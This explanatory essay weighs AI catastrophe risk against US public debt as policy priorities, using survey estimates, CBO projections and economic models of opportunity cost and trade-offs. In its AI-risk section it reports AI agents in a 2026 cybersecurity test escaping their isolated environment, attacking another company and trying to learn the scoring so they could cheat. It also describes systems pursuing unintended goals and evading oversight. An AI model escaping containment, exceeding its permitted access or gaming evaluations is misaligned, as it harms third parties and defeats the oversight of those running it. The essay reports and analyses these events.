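# AI risk and public debt as competing policy priorities: when the trade-off is real

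## What is being compared when AI risk is set against public debt?

In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing every human within the next decade above 10%. About two weeks later, Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, said in the committee's press release *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026) that a new projection of federal debt should be a "five-alarm fire" for every member of Congress. Anyone who takes both warnings seriously has to ask which problem deserves attention first, and whether attending to one means neglecting the other.

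Setting AI risk against public debt compares the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened with the money a government already owes and how that debt is growing.

### AI risk

AI risk means the chance that advanced AI causes a large-scale catastrophe, up to human extinction, through misuse or loss of control. It does not include harms that AI systems already cause in ordinary use, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a common reference for the evidence. Over 100 experts worked on it, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international bodies.

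Misuse is the easier route to picture. People use AI systems for fraud, cyberattacks or making biological weapons, and gain skills they would otherwise lack. Criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence on cyberattacks and fraud as strong and reports that the number of incidents is still rising fast. Fraud is not catastrophic, though, and catastrophic misuse, such as an engineered pandemic, is still inferred from what the systems can do. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It is hard to assess how much the practical difficulty of the work still holds novices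 back.

Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. For this to happen, the systems need capabilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and enough access to do damage once people deploy them. This tendency can arise without anyone acting maliciously, because training can leave a system with a goal that its developers did not intend. Researchers once trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This error is harmless in a game, but it would matter much more in a system that could hide what it was doing and had access to a power grid.

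The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not yet bring about loss of control, but it relied on evidence published before December 2025. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, summarises outside investigators' findings that some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The episode does not meet the definition of loss of control, because OpenAI did not lose control permanently, but it makes it harder to argue that such behaviour stays in the laboratory.

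Individual experts put the odds anywhere from effectively zero to near certainty, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and surveys narrow this range only a little. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority of very high answers pulled the average up. The research group AI Impacts asked a similar question in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Smartmania gives the median as 10% and the mean as 18%, from 1,489 answers. Only about a tenth of the people contacted took part, and it is unclear whether those who were worried were more likely to reply.

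These numbers do not all measure the same thing. The 2023 question covered both extinction and disempowerment and set no deadline, while Hubinger's estimate covered only extinction within ten years. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" while conceding that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Other experts find catastrophic loss of control implausible because they expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. This disagreement is largely about systems that do not exist yet, so present measurements cannot settle it. Concern about the pace of development may be more widespread than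 belief in any particular number. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

### Public debt

Public debt is what a government owes, and the two totals commonly used for the United States differ by about $8 trillion. Gross debt includes everything, even what the Treasury owes to other parts of the government, such as the Social Security trust funds. It was $40.2 trillion at the end of September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *US Debt Surges 105% in a Decade to $40.2T* (2026). Debt held by the public excludes those internal debts and comes to about $32 trillion. The economist Justin Wolfers explains the difference in Platypus Economics' *Could the AI Boom Solve America's Debt Problem?*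 Debt held by the public is the better guide to how debt affects the economy, because it is what the government has had to borrow from outside lenders. Politicians who want a larger number can still cite gross debt. The House Budget Committee (2026) opened its summary of the February projections with gross debt, at 123.1% of gross domestic product (GDP), when debt held by the public was about 100%.

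Economists divide a country's debt by its GDP, the value of what it produces in a year, because a larger economy can carry a larger debt. The result is called the debt ratio. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), or CBO, the nonpartisan agency that makes budget projections for Congress, publishes a baseline that projects debt as if tax and spending laws generally stayed as they are. In the February 2026 baseline, the debt ratio rises from 101% in 2026 to 120% in 2036, well past the previous record of 106% in 1946. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), from a group that campaigns for lower deficits, gives a projected ratio of 175% in 2056. It also shows annual interest costs growing from $970 billion (3.2% of GDP) in 2025 to a projected $2.1 trillion (4.6%) in 2036.

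Interest makes the rise in debt hard to reverse. The yearly deficit is projected to grow from 5.8% of GDP to 6.7% over the decade, but without interest it would shrink from 2.6% to 2.1%. Next year's debt ratio equals this year's ratio multiplied by (1 + r)/(1 + g), plus the deficit before interest as a share of GDP, where r is the average interest rate on the debt and g is the growth rate of GDP in current prices. If the ratio starts at 100%, growth is 3.8%, the interest rate is 3.5% and the deficit before interest is 2.1% of GDP, all close to the projections, the ratio rises to 101.8% after a year. With an interest rate of 4.5%, it rises to 102.8%.

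The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds is more than a percentage point above CBO's projection, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026), dated 8 October. This will soon raise the government's interest costs, because about a third of publicly held debt falls due within twelve months, according to Collection Industry News' *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day* (2026). The results for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, were otherwise close to the baseline. Debt held by the public was 100% of GDP, and the deficit was $2 trillion, $140 billion more than CBO had projected.

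CBO's October analysis of interest rates still started from February. Auerbach and Gale (2026), in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, varied the policies instead, assuming that Congress extends temporary tax cuts and maintains government services.

| Debt held by the public, share of GDP | 2036 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| CBO baseline, February 2026 | 120% | 175% |
| Temporary tax cuts extended, services maintained (Auerbach and Gale) | – | 211% |
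| Interest rates 0.5 to 1.5 points above baseline (Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget) | 124% to 133% | – |
| Interest rates rising gradually to 1 point above baseline (Senate Budget Committee, from CBO) | – | 222% |

One reason to worry about a rising debt-to-GDP ratio is crowding out. When the government borrows more, it competes with firms and households for savings. This raises interest rates, so some private investment does not happen. Gimbel (2026), in testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, cited a Budget Lab at Yale estimate that fiscal policy since 2015 had added about 49 percentage points of GDP to projected debt, which in turn raised long-term Treasury yields by about 0.97 of a percentage point. The damage to growth is gradual. CBO estimates that holding the debt ratio steady would raise GDP by 1.4% after 30 years, compared with the baseline.

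Economists also worry about fiscal space, which is a government's room to borrow more in an emergency without losing lenders' confidence. A country that enters a war or a pandemic with high debt has less of it. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Long Term Budget Outlook Leaves No Room for Costly Legislation* lists reduced fiscal space among the consequences of high debt, along with the risk of a fiscal crisis, in which investors lose confidence in the value of government debt and interest rates rise abruptly. Nobody knows at what debt ratio that would happen. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, told a panel in October, "I can't say for sure what is the deadline." Pringle (2026), in *Over the next decade, the U.S. Treasury will spend $20 trillion*, adds that debt hawks have predicted a crisis for many years and it has not yet come.

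### How the two problems differ

In the baseline projection, the debt ratio rises by about two points a year, and Congress receives a new warning each time. The AI scenarios that researchers fear most could arrive with much less notice. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". But a fiscal crisis would be sudden too, and people could also lose control of AI slowly as they come to rely on it for one decision after another.

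The most important difference is probably that harm from AI could be, in Christiano's word, "irreversible." Debt ratios can fall, as the American one did after 1946, and its average over the past fifty years is about half of today's level. Some of the damage from debt lasts, because nobody can go back and make the investments that high interest rates prevented, but a country can recover from it, whereas humanity cannot recover from extinction. Smaller steps in AI development can also be irreversible. For example, a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it for anyone to download.

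Public debt is also easier to measure than AI risk. Government auditors can calculate what the United States owes and check last year's projection against the result. Long-range projections still change a lot. In 2025 CBO projected a debt ratio of 156% in 2055, and a year later it projected 172%. But people who dispute those figures share a method and a record of past errors. No such record exists for an AI catastrophe, and nobody can tell whether a forecast of 5% or 50% is more accurate until it is too late to use the answer.

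Finally, American debt is mainly an American problem, and Congress has the legal power to deal with it, although turmoil in the Treasury bond market would spread abroad. A dangerous AI system could harm people far from the country that built it. No government can fully protect its people by spending alone, without other governments, and each has some reason to leave the expense to others.

### Three claims that are often run together

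Arguments that set one problem against another tend to mix three claims:

- Size: problem A is bigger than problem B.
- Additional effort: more effort does more good on A than on B.
- Rivalry: effort on A comes at the expense of effort on B.

None of them implies either of the others, as an invented example shows. A town has an old dam and a dangerous road junction. Over twenty years, the expected harm from the dam (a small chance of disaster multiplied by a very large loss) is $100 million, and from the junction $10 million. The dam is the bigger problem, but additional money would do more good at the junction. The town has already strengthened the dam, and another $1 million would lower its expected harm by only $500,000, while $1 million for traffic lights would prevent $4 million of harm at the junction.

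Now suppose the money for the dam comes from a national grant that the town may spend only on dams. A dollar for the dam then takes nothing from the junction. If both projects instead draw on one fixed town budget, every dollar for the dam is a dollar less for the junction. The source of the money determines whether the projects compete for it, but not which problem is bigger or where the next dollar would do more good.

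Economists use the word *marginal* for the next unit of money or effort, as opposed to the total. The total expected harm from the dam is $100 million, while the marginal benefit of spending another $1 million there is $500,000. Total and marginal differ just as widely for public debt, which stands at about $32 trillion. If the Budget Lab's estimate holds in proportion, cutting projected debt by one percent of GDP, or about $470 billion in 2036, would lower long-term interest rates by roughly 0.02 percentage points. That may be well worth having, but no one could know this from the size of the debt alone. Likewise, someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% still has to show that more AI safety work (research, testing, regulation and diplomacy meant to lower AI risk) would reduce that chance, and by how much.

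*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative use of a resource. Under the single town budget, spending $1 million on the dam means giving up $4 million of prevented harm at the junction. Under the grant, the opportunity cost is whatever the money could have done at another dam, not at the junction. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget applies this idea when it writes that "every dollar spent on interest is a dollar unavailable for other purposes". That is true, but it does not specify which purposes. To argue that interest payments displace AI safety work, one would have to show that Congress would otherwise have spent the money on that work. Time also has an opportunity cost, since a Senate aide who gives a week to a budget bill cannot give the same week to a bill on AI testing.

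An argument that a government should work on AI risk instead of debt, or on debt instead of AI risk, therefore has to show both that additional effort would do more good on the preferred problem and that working on one reduces what the government can do about the other. The size of a problem is at most a clue to where additional effort would do more good. If the two don't compete, the government can work on both, provided that each effort is worth its cost.

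## Why is the comparison so often put as a choice?

Ken Buck, who represented Colorado in the House until 2024, set debt against AI in a July 2026 newspaper column, *The Real Threat to Young Americans' Jobs Isn't AI*. Buck (2026) complains that concern about automation has "sucked the oxygen out of the room" while almost everyone ignores the federal debt, a "bigger, more immediate threat" to jobs and wages. He argues mainly that federal borrowing crowds out private investment, which he blames for lost jobs and slower growth. He cites a CBO estimate that each dollar of federal borrowing reduces private investment by 33 cents. He also cites an analysis by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which projected that the debt path of 2025 would leave the United States with over 1 million fewer jobs by 2035 and 3.6 million fewer by 2075. (The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *The Rising National Debt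 Means Fewer Jobs, Lower Wages for Young People* gives the 2035 figure as 1.2 million.)

Buck does not estimate how many jobs AI will eliminate, so a reader cannot tell which loss is larger. He describes the two problems as competing only for attention, and he names nothing Congress is doing about AI that it could drop to cut the deficit. He also writes about employment and never discusses the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a reader could accept every number in the column and still think that risk deserves more effort.

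The commentator Dylan Ratigan looks at the same young workers but worries about AI instead of debt. *The Young Jobs Abyss Is the Biggest Risk We Face* (Ratigan, 2026) relies on a Stanford study of workers aged 22 to 25. In the occupations most exposed to AI, their employment was about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of less exposed workers, mainly because firms hired fewer beginners. Buck counts unemployment above 9% among people in their early twenties as part of the damage from debt. If Ratigan is right, AI may explain some of that unemployment, but neither writer tries to separate the two causes.

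### Catastrophe against other problems

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made one of the strongest claims that preventing catastrophe should come first. He wrote that reducing existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future, should be "a dominant consideration" for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. *A Detailed Critique of One Section*, which quotes him, explains that the future could contain trillions of lives, so even a small reduction in the chance of losing it would be worth an enormous amount. On this view, public debt could hardly ever come first if more effort would lower the risk at all.

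The psychologist Steven Pinker argued the opposite in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He wrote that humanity "has a finite budget of resources, brainpower, and anxiety" and that "You can't worry about everything." He wanted to keep attention on climate change and nuclear war. People judge how likely a disaster is by how easily they can picture it, so a vivid but far-fetched scenario can attract as much worry as a real danger and dilute the sense of urgency. He also feared fatalism. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. Fatalism is a separate objection from the limited budget, though, because a fatalist does less about every problem.

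A finite budget for worry does not by itself favour climate change over AI. If AI risk is real, that limit is a reason to direct some of the worry at AI. Pinker's conclusion depends on his belief that annihilation by AI resembles the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates. The world spent about $100 billion fixing it before 2000, and he says that countries that had not prepared had no problems either. He also found it absurd that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control without testing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during a test. The incident was far from annihilation, but it suggests that testing is a weaker safeguard than Pinker assumed.

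*A Detailed Critique of One Section* replies that when Pinker asks how much thought "we" should give to such risks, he does not make clear whether he means specialists or the general public. The difference also matters for his argument that people have a limited capacity for worry, since a few dozen researchers can study engineered pathogens without making anyone else anxious. The critique adds that alarm sometimes works, as when warnings about the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

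In mid-2023 an editorial in *Nature* presented a similar choice within AI policy, under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also argued that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that *Nature*'s editors lacked the expertise to say that AI catastrophe was that unlikely.

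Price and Connelly are right about worry in general, but their reply does not help a committee with time for only one hearing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) makes a narrower case that fits such situations better. Because resources are increasingly limited, it recommends that policymakers and researchers give "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent AI risks, while still learning about the existential threat. People can debate whether this is the right way to divide time and energy.

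The most widely cited warning about AI extinction calls for reducing that risk to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the one-sentence statement, which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed. It does not ask for money or attention to be moved from pandemics to AI, but critics still treated it as competing with other priorities. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objected that global priorities must be urgent as well as important, and pointed to the pandemic, the danger of nuclear war over Ukraine, and climate change. The statement is easy to read this way because "priority" usually means something that comes before other things. It also doesn't specify how much effort AI should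 get, so readers have to guess what would get less.

### Rankings and the $50 billion question

The comparison is often put as a choice partly because of how people ask about problems. A pollster who asks for the most important problem gets one answer from each person, and a ranked list has one first place, whether or not the items compete for anything. Headlines also single out one problem. The headline of Buck's column says AI is not the real threat, yet near the end he writes that young people "are not wrong to worry" about it. Ratigan's title describes its subject as the biggest risk of all, but in the text he calls it the biggest risk "from AI in the next three years", which leaves war and debt out of the comparison.

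The best-known attempt to rank the world's problems is the 2004 Copenhagen Consensus, organised by the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg. He asked eight economists what the world should do first with an extra $50 billion to improve global welfare. Over five days they considered 38 proposals on ten problems and ranked 17 of them. According to Copenhagen Consensus' *HIV/AIDS, Hunger, Free Trade and Malaria Top Experts' List* (2004), the panel put HIV/AIDS first, recommending $27 billion to prevent about 28 million cases by 2010, with benefits almost forty times the cost. Vitamins and minerals for malnourished people came second, at $12 billion, followed by free trade, which would cost very little, and malaria, at $13 billion. These sums total $52 billion, slightly over the budget. The panel ranked three climate proposals, including the Kyoto Protocol, last and labelled them "bad".

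The panel gave nothing to the proposals it ranked below malaria, including five it had rated "good". This method makes such results likely because, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Giving Aid Effectively* explains, a panel with a fixed sum will leave out some projects whose benefits exceed their costs.

The economist Jeffrey Sachs objected in *Seeking a global solution* (2004) that the fixed sum had created the conflict. He calculated that $50 billion over five years came to about 0.03% of rich countries' annual income. In 2002 an international conference had urged those countries to work towards giving 0.7% of their national income in aid. They were giving 0.25%, and reaching the target would have added about $140 billion a year, 14 times the panel's annual budget. With that money, Sachs wrote, the world could both fight particular diseases and improve whole health systems, and could pay for both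 small water projects and long-term climate policy.

Lomborg (2005), in *$50 billion*, answered that refusing to discuss priorities does not remove the need for them. Governments then favour the problems that get the most media attention, like an overcrowded hospital that rushes through the patients whose families make the most fuss. He agreed that $50 billion was too little but thought it realistic, since the share of income that rich countries gave in aid had halved since 1965. Even $800 billion would have to be spent in some order, he argued, and the extra money would only decide "how far down the list we go".

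Lomborg is right that governments make choices whether or not anyone writes a list, but the list may change when the budget grows. Suppose that projects A and B cost $10 billion each and bring benefits of $40 billion and $30 billion, while C costs $60 billion and brings $200 billion. With $20 billion to spend, the best choice is A and B. With $70 billion, it is A and C. Projects can also depend on one another. Anne Mills, who wrote the panel's background paper on communicable diseases, warned that programmes against malaria and HIV/AIDS would succeed only if they also strengthened health services. Yet the panel rated a general expansion of basic health services no better than "fair".

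The quarrel over climate policy was partly about whether the programmes were worth their cost, which a larger budget would not have settled. Lomborg said they would cost more than they brought in, and if so, they would not be worthwhile at any budget. Sachs pointed out that the panel's own background paper had found that an aggressive global carbon tax would bring benefits worth twice its cost.

The organisers chose the sum, and they later changed it. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Expert advice to do the most good* records that the 2008 panel had a hypothetical $75 billion. Governments also decide how much money there is to divide. Quiggin (2005), in *Copenhagen review*, noted that the Danish government that had put Lomborg in charge of its Environmental Assessment Institute repeatedly cut foreign aid. But Lomborg credited the project with inspiring the same government to spend more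 on HIV/AIDS.

People who deal with fixed budgets every day may expect any two problems to compete for the same money. Many budgets are fixed, at least for a while. A household has to live on its income, and a research agency cannot spend more this year than the legislature has given it. But Congress has no fund that it must divide between AI safety work and deficit reduction. Someone who ranks the two as if it did is assuming a fixed budget, as Lomborg did openly with his $50 billion.

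### Dismissing one problem by pointing to another

The *fallacy of relative privation* is dismissing a problem because a worse one exists. A doctor commits it by refusing to set a broken arm because other people have cancer. But if a cancer patient needs the same doctor at the same moment, treating the broken arm has an opportunity cost, and it may be right to make that patient wait.

BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes how talk of extinction encourages this mistake: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" Warning of extinction does not make biased software any less harmful. Nor do present harms make a future catastrophe less likely, although *Nature*'s headline, read alone, suggests that they are a reason to stop discussing it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* similarly objects that a focus on "long-term imagined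 risks" does a disservice to people whom AI already harms. That could be a fair point about opportunity cost, but it would need an account of what those people lose and who would otherwise have provided it. Calling the long-term risks "imagined" also assumes that they are not real, which is the point in dispute.

To make a legitimate argument about opportunity cost, a person has to identify the limited resource and who controls it. A Senate aide might say that the committee has one free date this autumn and that a hearing on interest costs would achieve more than one on AI testing. The aide can say this while believing that AI could kill everyone, and the argument no longer applies if the committee finds a second date. Someone who dismisses AI risk because they think the debt is worse would still dismiss it if the committee had plenty of free dates.

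Some writers deny that present and future harms from AI compete for attention. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, take extinction risk seriously, while Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is sceptical of it. Both nevertheless argue that work on present problems would also help with longer-term ones. If that is right, some AI rules would serve people worried about either kind of harm. The argument does not apply to public debt, because a rule against biased hiring software would not reduce the deficit.

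### Who gains from delay

When lawmakers put one problem first, they usually delay another, and some people profit from the delay. An article in Scientific American accuses AI companies of using talk of existential risk to distract regulators from real harms with imaginary scenarios. It describes the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in 2023 as toothless. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* argues that if the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. Their failure to do so is weak evidence of bad faith, because a company can fear the technology and still expect its competitors to keep developing it if it stops. The charge also fits the academic signatories poorly, since they have no data centres to protect.

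Companies could gain just as much if Congress put the debt first, since an AI developer might then avoid safety rules for another year. People who would lose from higher taxes or lower spending benefit when any other emergency comes first. Buck suspects that members of Congress avoid the debt partly because they could lose their seats for saying no to spending. Such motives are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong. Price and Connelly warn that people with a stake in the outcome also have a reason to discredit those who bring bad news.

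### Trade-offs that people overlook

Experiments suggest that people often overlook opportunity costs, which they would be good at noticing if they always saw problems as rivals. Shane Frederick and colleagues, in *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (2009), asked people to imagine finding a video they would enjoy, on sale for $14.99. One group chose between buying it and not buying it. Another group had the same choice, but with a reminder that not buying would leave the $14.99 for other purchases. Everyone must have known this already, yet 75% of the first group chose to buy, compared with 55% of the second. The evidence is limited because the purchase was imaginary, and some participants may have taken the reminder as a hint to be thrifty. Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög, in *Opportunity Cost Neglect in Public Policy* (2020), found a similar tendency in decisions about public spending.

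People can neglect opportunity costs and still see rival priorities everywhere, because those who seldom think of alternatives unprompted will tend to compare a problem with whichever alternative somebody mentions, even if it is not the one that would be given up. Lomborg's panel compared malaria programmes with carbon taxes because both were on its list. American military spending was not on the list, although Sachs noted that it had risen by $150 billion a year in three years, three times the panel's whole budget. Similarly, a senator who reads Buck's column may postpone a bill on AI testing to focus on the debt, but end up using the time for a highway bill.

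## When does effort on one problem reduce effort on another?

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to divide between two problems. It funds the best projects first, so on either problem the first few million do a lot of good and later millions do less. Suppose spending x million on the first problem produces benefits worth 60·ln(1 + x) million dollars, and spending y million on the second produces benefits worth 40·ln(1 + y) million dollars. The logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as spending increases.

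When the foundation has spent $x million on the first problem and $y million on the second, one more million does about $60/(1 + x) million of good on the first or $40/(1 + y) million on the second. If these amounts differ, the foundation can do more good by moving money to the problem with the higher one. The best split makes them equal, so 1 + x must be 1.5 times 1 + y. Since x and y total 100, 1 + x and 1 + y total 102, which makes them 61.2 and 40.8. The foundation therefore spends about $60.2 million on the first problem and $39.8 million on the second, and the last million spent on each does about $0.98 million of good.

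This split gives the more promising problem more of the money, but far from all of it, and brings a total benefit of about $395 million. If the director moves another $10 million to the first problem because it is the bigger one, the foundation gains $9.1 million of benefit there and loses $11.2 million on the other. Spending everything on the first problem would bring only $277 million.

The common value of 0.98 is the *shadow price* of the budget, meaning how much more good the foundation could do with one more unit of money. A third problem deserves a share of this budget only if the first million spent on it would do more than $0.98 million of good. This rule works when the foundation can divide its money finely and each million does less good than the one before. If a project can only be funded in full, at $80 million, the foundation has to compare whole packages of projects instead.

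### When the conflict disappears

Now suppose the foundation's founder left two separate funds of $50 million, one for each problem, and forbade transfers between them. The last million does $1.18 million of good on the first problem and $0.78 million on the second, so each fund has its own shadow price. The total benefit is about $2 million lower than under the best split, but the two problems no longer compete, just as the town's dam did not compete with its road junction when a national grant paid for the dam.

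The founder did face a trade-off when deciding how much money to put in each fund. Two problems can therefore present a trade-off for the person who sets the budgets but not for the people who spend them. For example, a legislature may have to choose between funding two agencies, even though the head of either agency cannot help or harm the other agency.

Two problems can also share a single budget without competing for it. Suppose the foundation with the undivided $100 million can return money to its donor, who would get a dollar of benefit from each dollar. The last million it spent produced only $0.98 million of benefit, so it should now spend $59 million on the first problem and $39 million on the second, where the last million produces exactly $1 million of benefit, and return the other $2 million. If the first problem becomes slightly more urgent, so that its benefit is 61·ln(1 + x),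 the foundation raises its spending there to $60 million, still spends $39 million on the second problem, and returns $1 million less to the donor. Spending more on one problem would mean spending less on the other only if the two together called for more than $100 million.

A trade-off therefore exists only when both efforts draw on the same resource and together reach its limit. There is none when the problems have separate funds, even if each fund is fully spent, or when they share a budget with money left over. The same test applies to other limits, such as the hours a committee can sit or the number of engineers who can test an AI system.

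### Debt as the source of the money

Congress has more freedom than the foundation because it can also increase the total federal budget. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (CBO, 2026) projected federal spending of $7.449 trillion and revenue of $5.596 trillion in fiscal year 2026, with the Treasury borrowing the difference.

Public debt is an unusual competing priority for AI risk. A donor can fund either malaria or HIV/AIDS programmes, but borrowing is partly how Congress funds everything else. If Congress gives $100 million to AI safety work without raising a tax or cutting another programme, the Treasury borrows the money and the debt grows by $100 million. That trade-off is real, but $100 million of road repairs or a tax cut of the same size would add just as much to the debt, so it is no special reason to refuse AI safety work.

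If the country does not repay $100 million of its debt, it gives up roughly $3.2 million a year in interest savings. CBO does not publish this estimate, but its totals include net interest of $1,039 billion on a debt of $32,095 billion, or about 3.2%. New loans have higher interest rates than the average old one. CBO projected a rate of 4.1% on ten-year Treasury notes in 2026, and by early October the market rate was more than a percentage point higher. At that rate, the saving would be more than $5 million a year.

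Borrowing also crowds out private investment. Ken Buck cites a CBO figure of 33 cents per dollar borrowed, so borrowing $100 million displaces $33 million of investment. Suppose, for illustration, that this investment would have earned 8% a year. Savers who buy government bonds instead still receive 3.2%, so the additional loss is 4.8%, or about $1.6 million a year. Adding the interest brings the total to about $4.8 million a year.

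To justify borrowing $100 million, AI safety work would have to bring, for example, benefits worth more than $4.8 million every year, or a single benefit worth more than about $160 million in ten years' time. These interest rates include inflation, so the future benefits should include it too. Most AI safety work earns no revenue, and its benefit is the harm it prevents. Someone who thinks $100 million of testing would reduce expected harm by $1 billion will want to borrow the money even at much higher interest rates, while someone who thinks the testing would achieve nothing will refuse at any rate. Opinions about AI risk differ far more than estimates of the cost of borrowing, so that cost will seldom determine whether someone supports the spending.

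Spending on AI safety might reduce effort on the debt if the country were close to a fiscal crisis, because the next dollar of borrowing could then cost much more than its interest. The ordinary cost of borrowing is also likely to rise. Auerbach and Gale note that, in CBO's projections, the average interest rate on the debt exceeds the growth rate of the economy by 2031. If the Treasury never repays a loan and borrows more to cover the interest, the resulting debt shrinks relative to the economy until then and grows afterwards. Anyone worried about this has good reason to hold AI safety work to a higher standard, as long as they hold every other programme to the same standard.

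A sum of $100 million is too small to noticeably affect interest rates or fiscal space. The Treasury pays an average of $2.8 billion a day in interest this year, according to the Peterson Foundation's *Any way you look at it interest costs on the national debt*, so $100 million covers less than an hour of interest. The cost still matters, because thousands of other programmes are just as small and Congress cannot ignore the cost of all of them.

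The foundation also points out that existing debt could reduce new effort, because interest makes it harder to pay for anything else. Interest takes 18.6% of federal revenue this year and would take 25.8% in 2036. But CBO projects that interest will rise by 1.3% of GDP over the decade and the deficit by 0.9% of GDP, so the Treasury would borrow most of the increase. AI safety work would lose money only if Congress responded to the interest bill by cutting that work or refusing to start it.

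Congress could also pay for AI safety work with a new fee on AI developers, which would not add to the debt. Someone worried about debt could fairly object that the fee could have gone to repaying some of it, as any federal dollar could. But that objection holds only if Congress would have passed the fee to repay debt.

### Complements and substitutes

Effort on one problem can also change the value of effort on another, even when the two draw on separate budgets. Two efforts are *complements* if more of one makes the other more valuable, and *substitutes* if it makes the other less valuable. The foundation's efforts on its two problems were neither, because the benefit of spending on one did not depend on what it spent on the other.

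AI safety work and debt reduction are probably complements in one respect, because people will benefit from debt reduction only if they are still alive. CBO expects that holding the debt ratio steady would make the economy 1.4% larger after 30 years. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone before then, the expected gain is 1.26%. Halving that chance would raise it to 1.33%. This gives someone who cares about the debt in 2056 a modest reason to support AI safety work too.

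Reducing AI risk and reducing public debt can also be substitutes. If criminals used AI to shut down the payment system for a month, a government with ample room to borrow could keep firms and households afloat. The attack would then do less damage, so preventing it would be worth somewhat less. Likewise, a government that has made such attacks rare needs less room for emergency borrowing. This reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, because borrowing afterwards could help no one.

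Two efforts can compete for money even when they are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. Fire engines and hydrants are complements, but a town with a fixed fire budget still has to choose how many of each to buy. It is usually better to spread money between complements, while the case for concentrating it on one effort is stronger when the two are substitutes.

### Two catastrophes at once

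Economists usually judge each project on its own and approve it if its benefit exceeds its cost. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that this test can fail when projects are large enough to change how rich everyone is. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, which is the largest share of their spending on goods and services (consumption) that people would give up, now and in the future, to avert it.

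Their simplest example has two periods, today and later, and two catastrophes that will certainly happen later unless people avert them. Each would halve consumption. Consumption is 1 today, and later it will be 0.25 if both catastrophes strike, 0.5 if one does and 1 if neither does. Welfare depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Martin and Pindyck set it at 2, so a unit of consumption is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and total welfare is −(1/consumption today + 1/consumption later). Welfare is always negative on this scale, and closer to zero is better.

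If people do nothing, welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5. Averting one catastrophe at no cost would raise it to −(1 + 2) = −3. Giving up a share w of consumption in both periods would lower that to −3/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 0.40, so people would give up at most 40% of their consumption to avert one catastrophe. Averting both at no cost would raise welfare to −2, and −2/(1 − w) equals −5 when w is 0.60, so they would give up at most 60% to avert both.

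If averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, each passes the usual test, because 0.40 is more than 0.35. The next table shows consumption and welfare after people have paid.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

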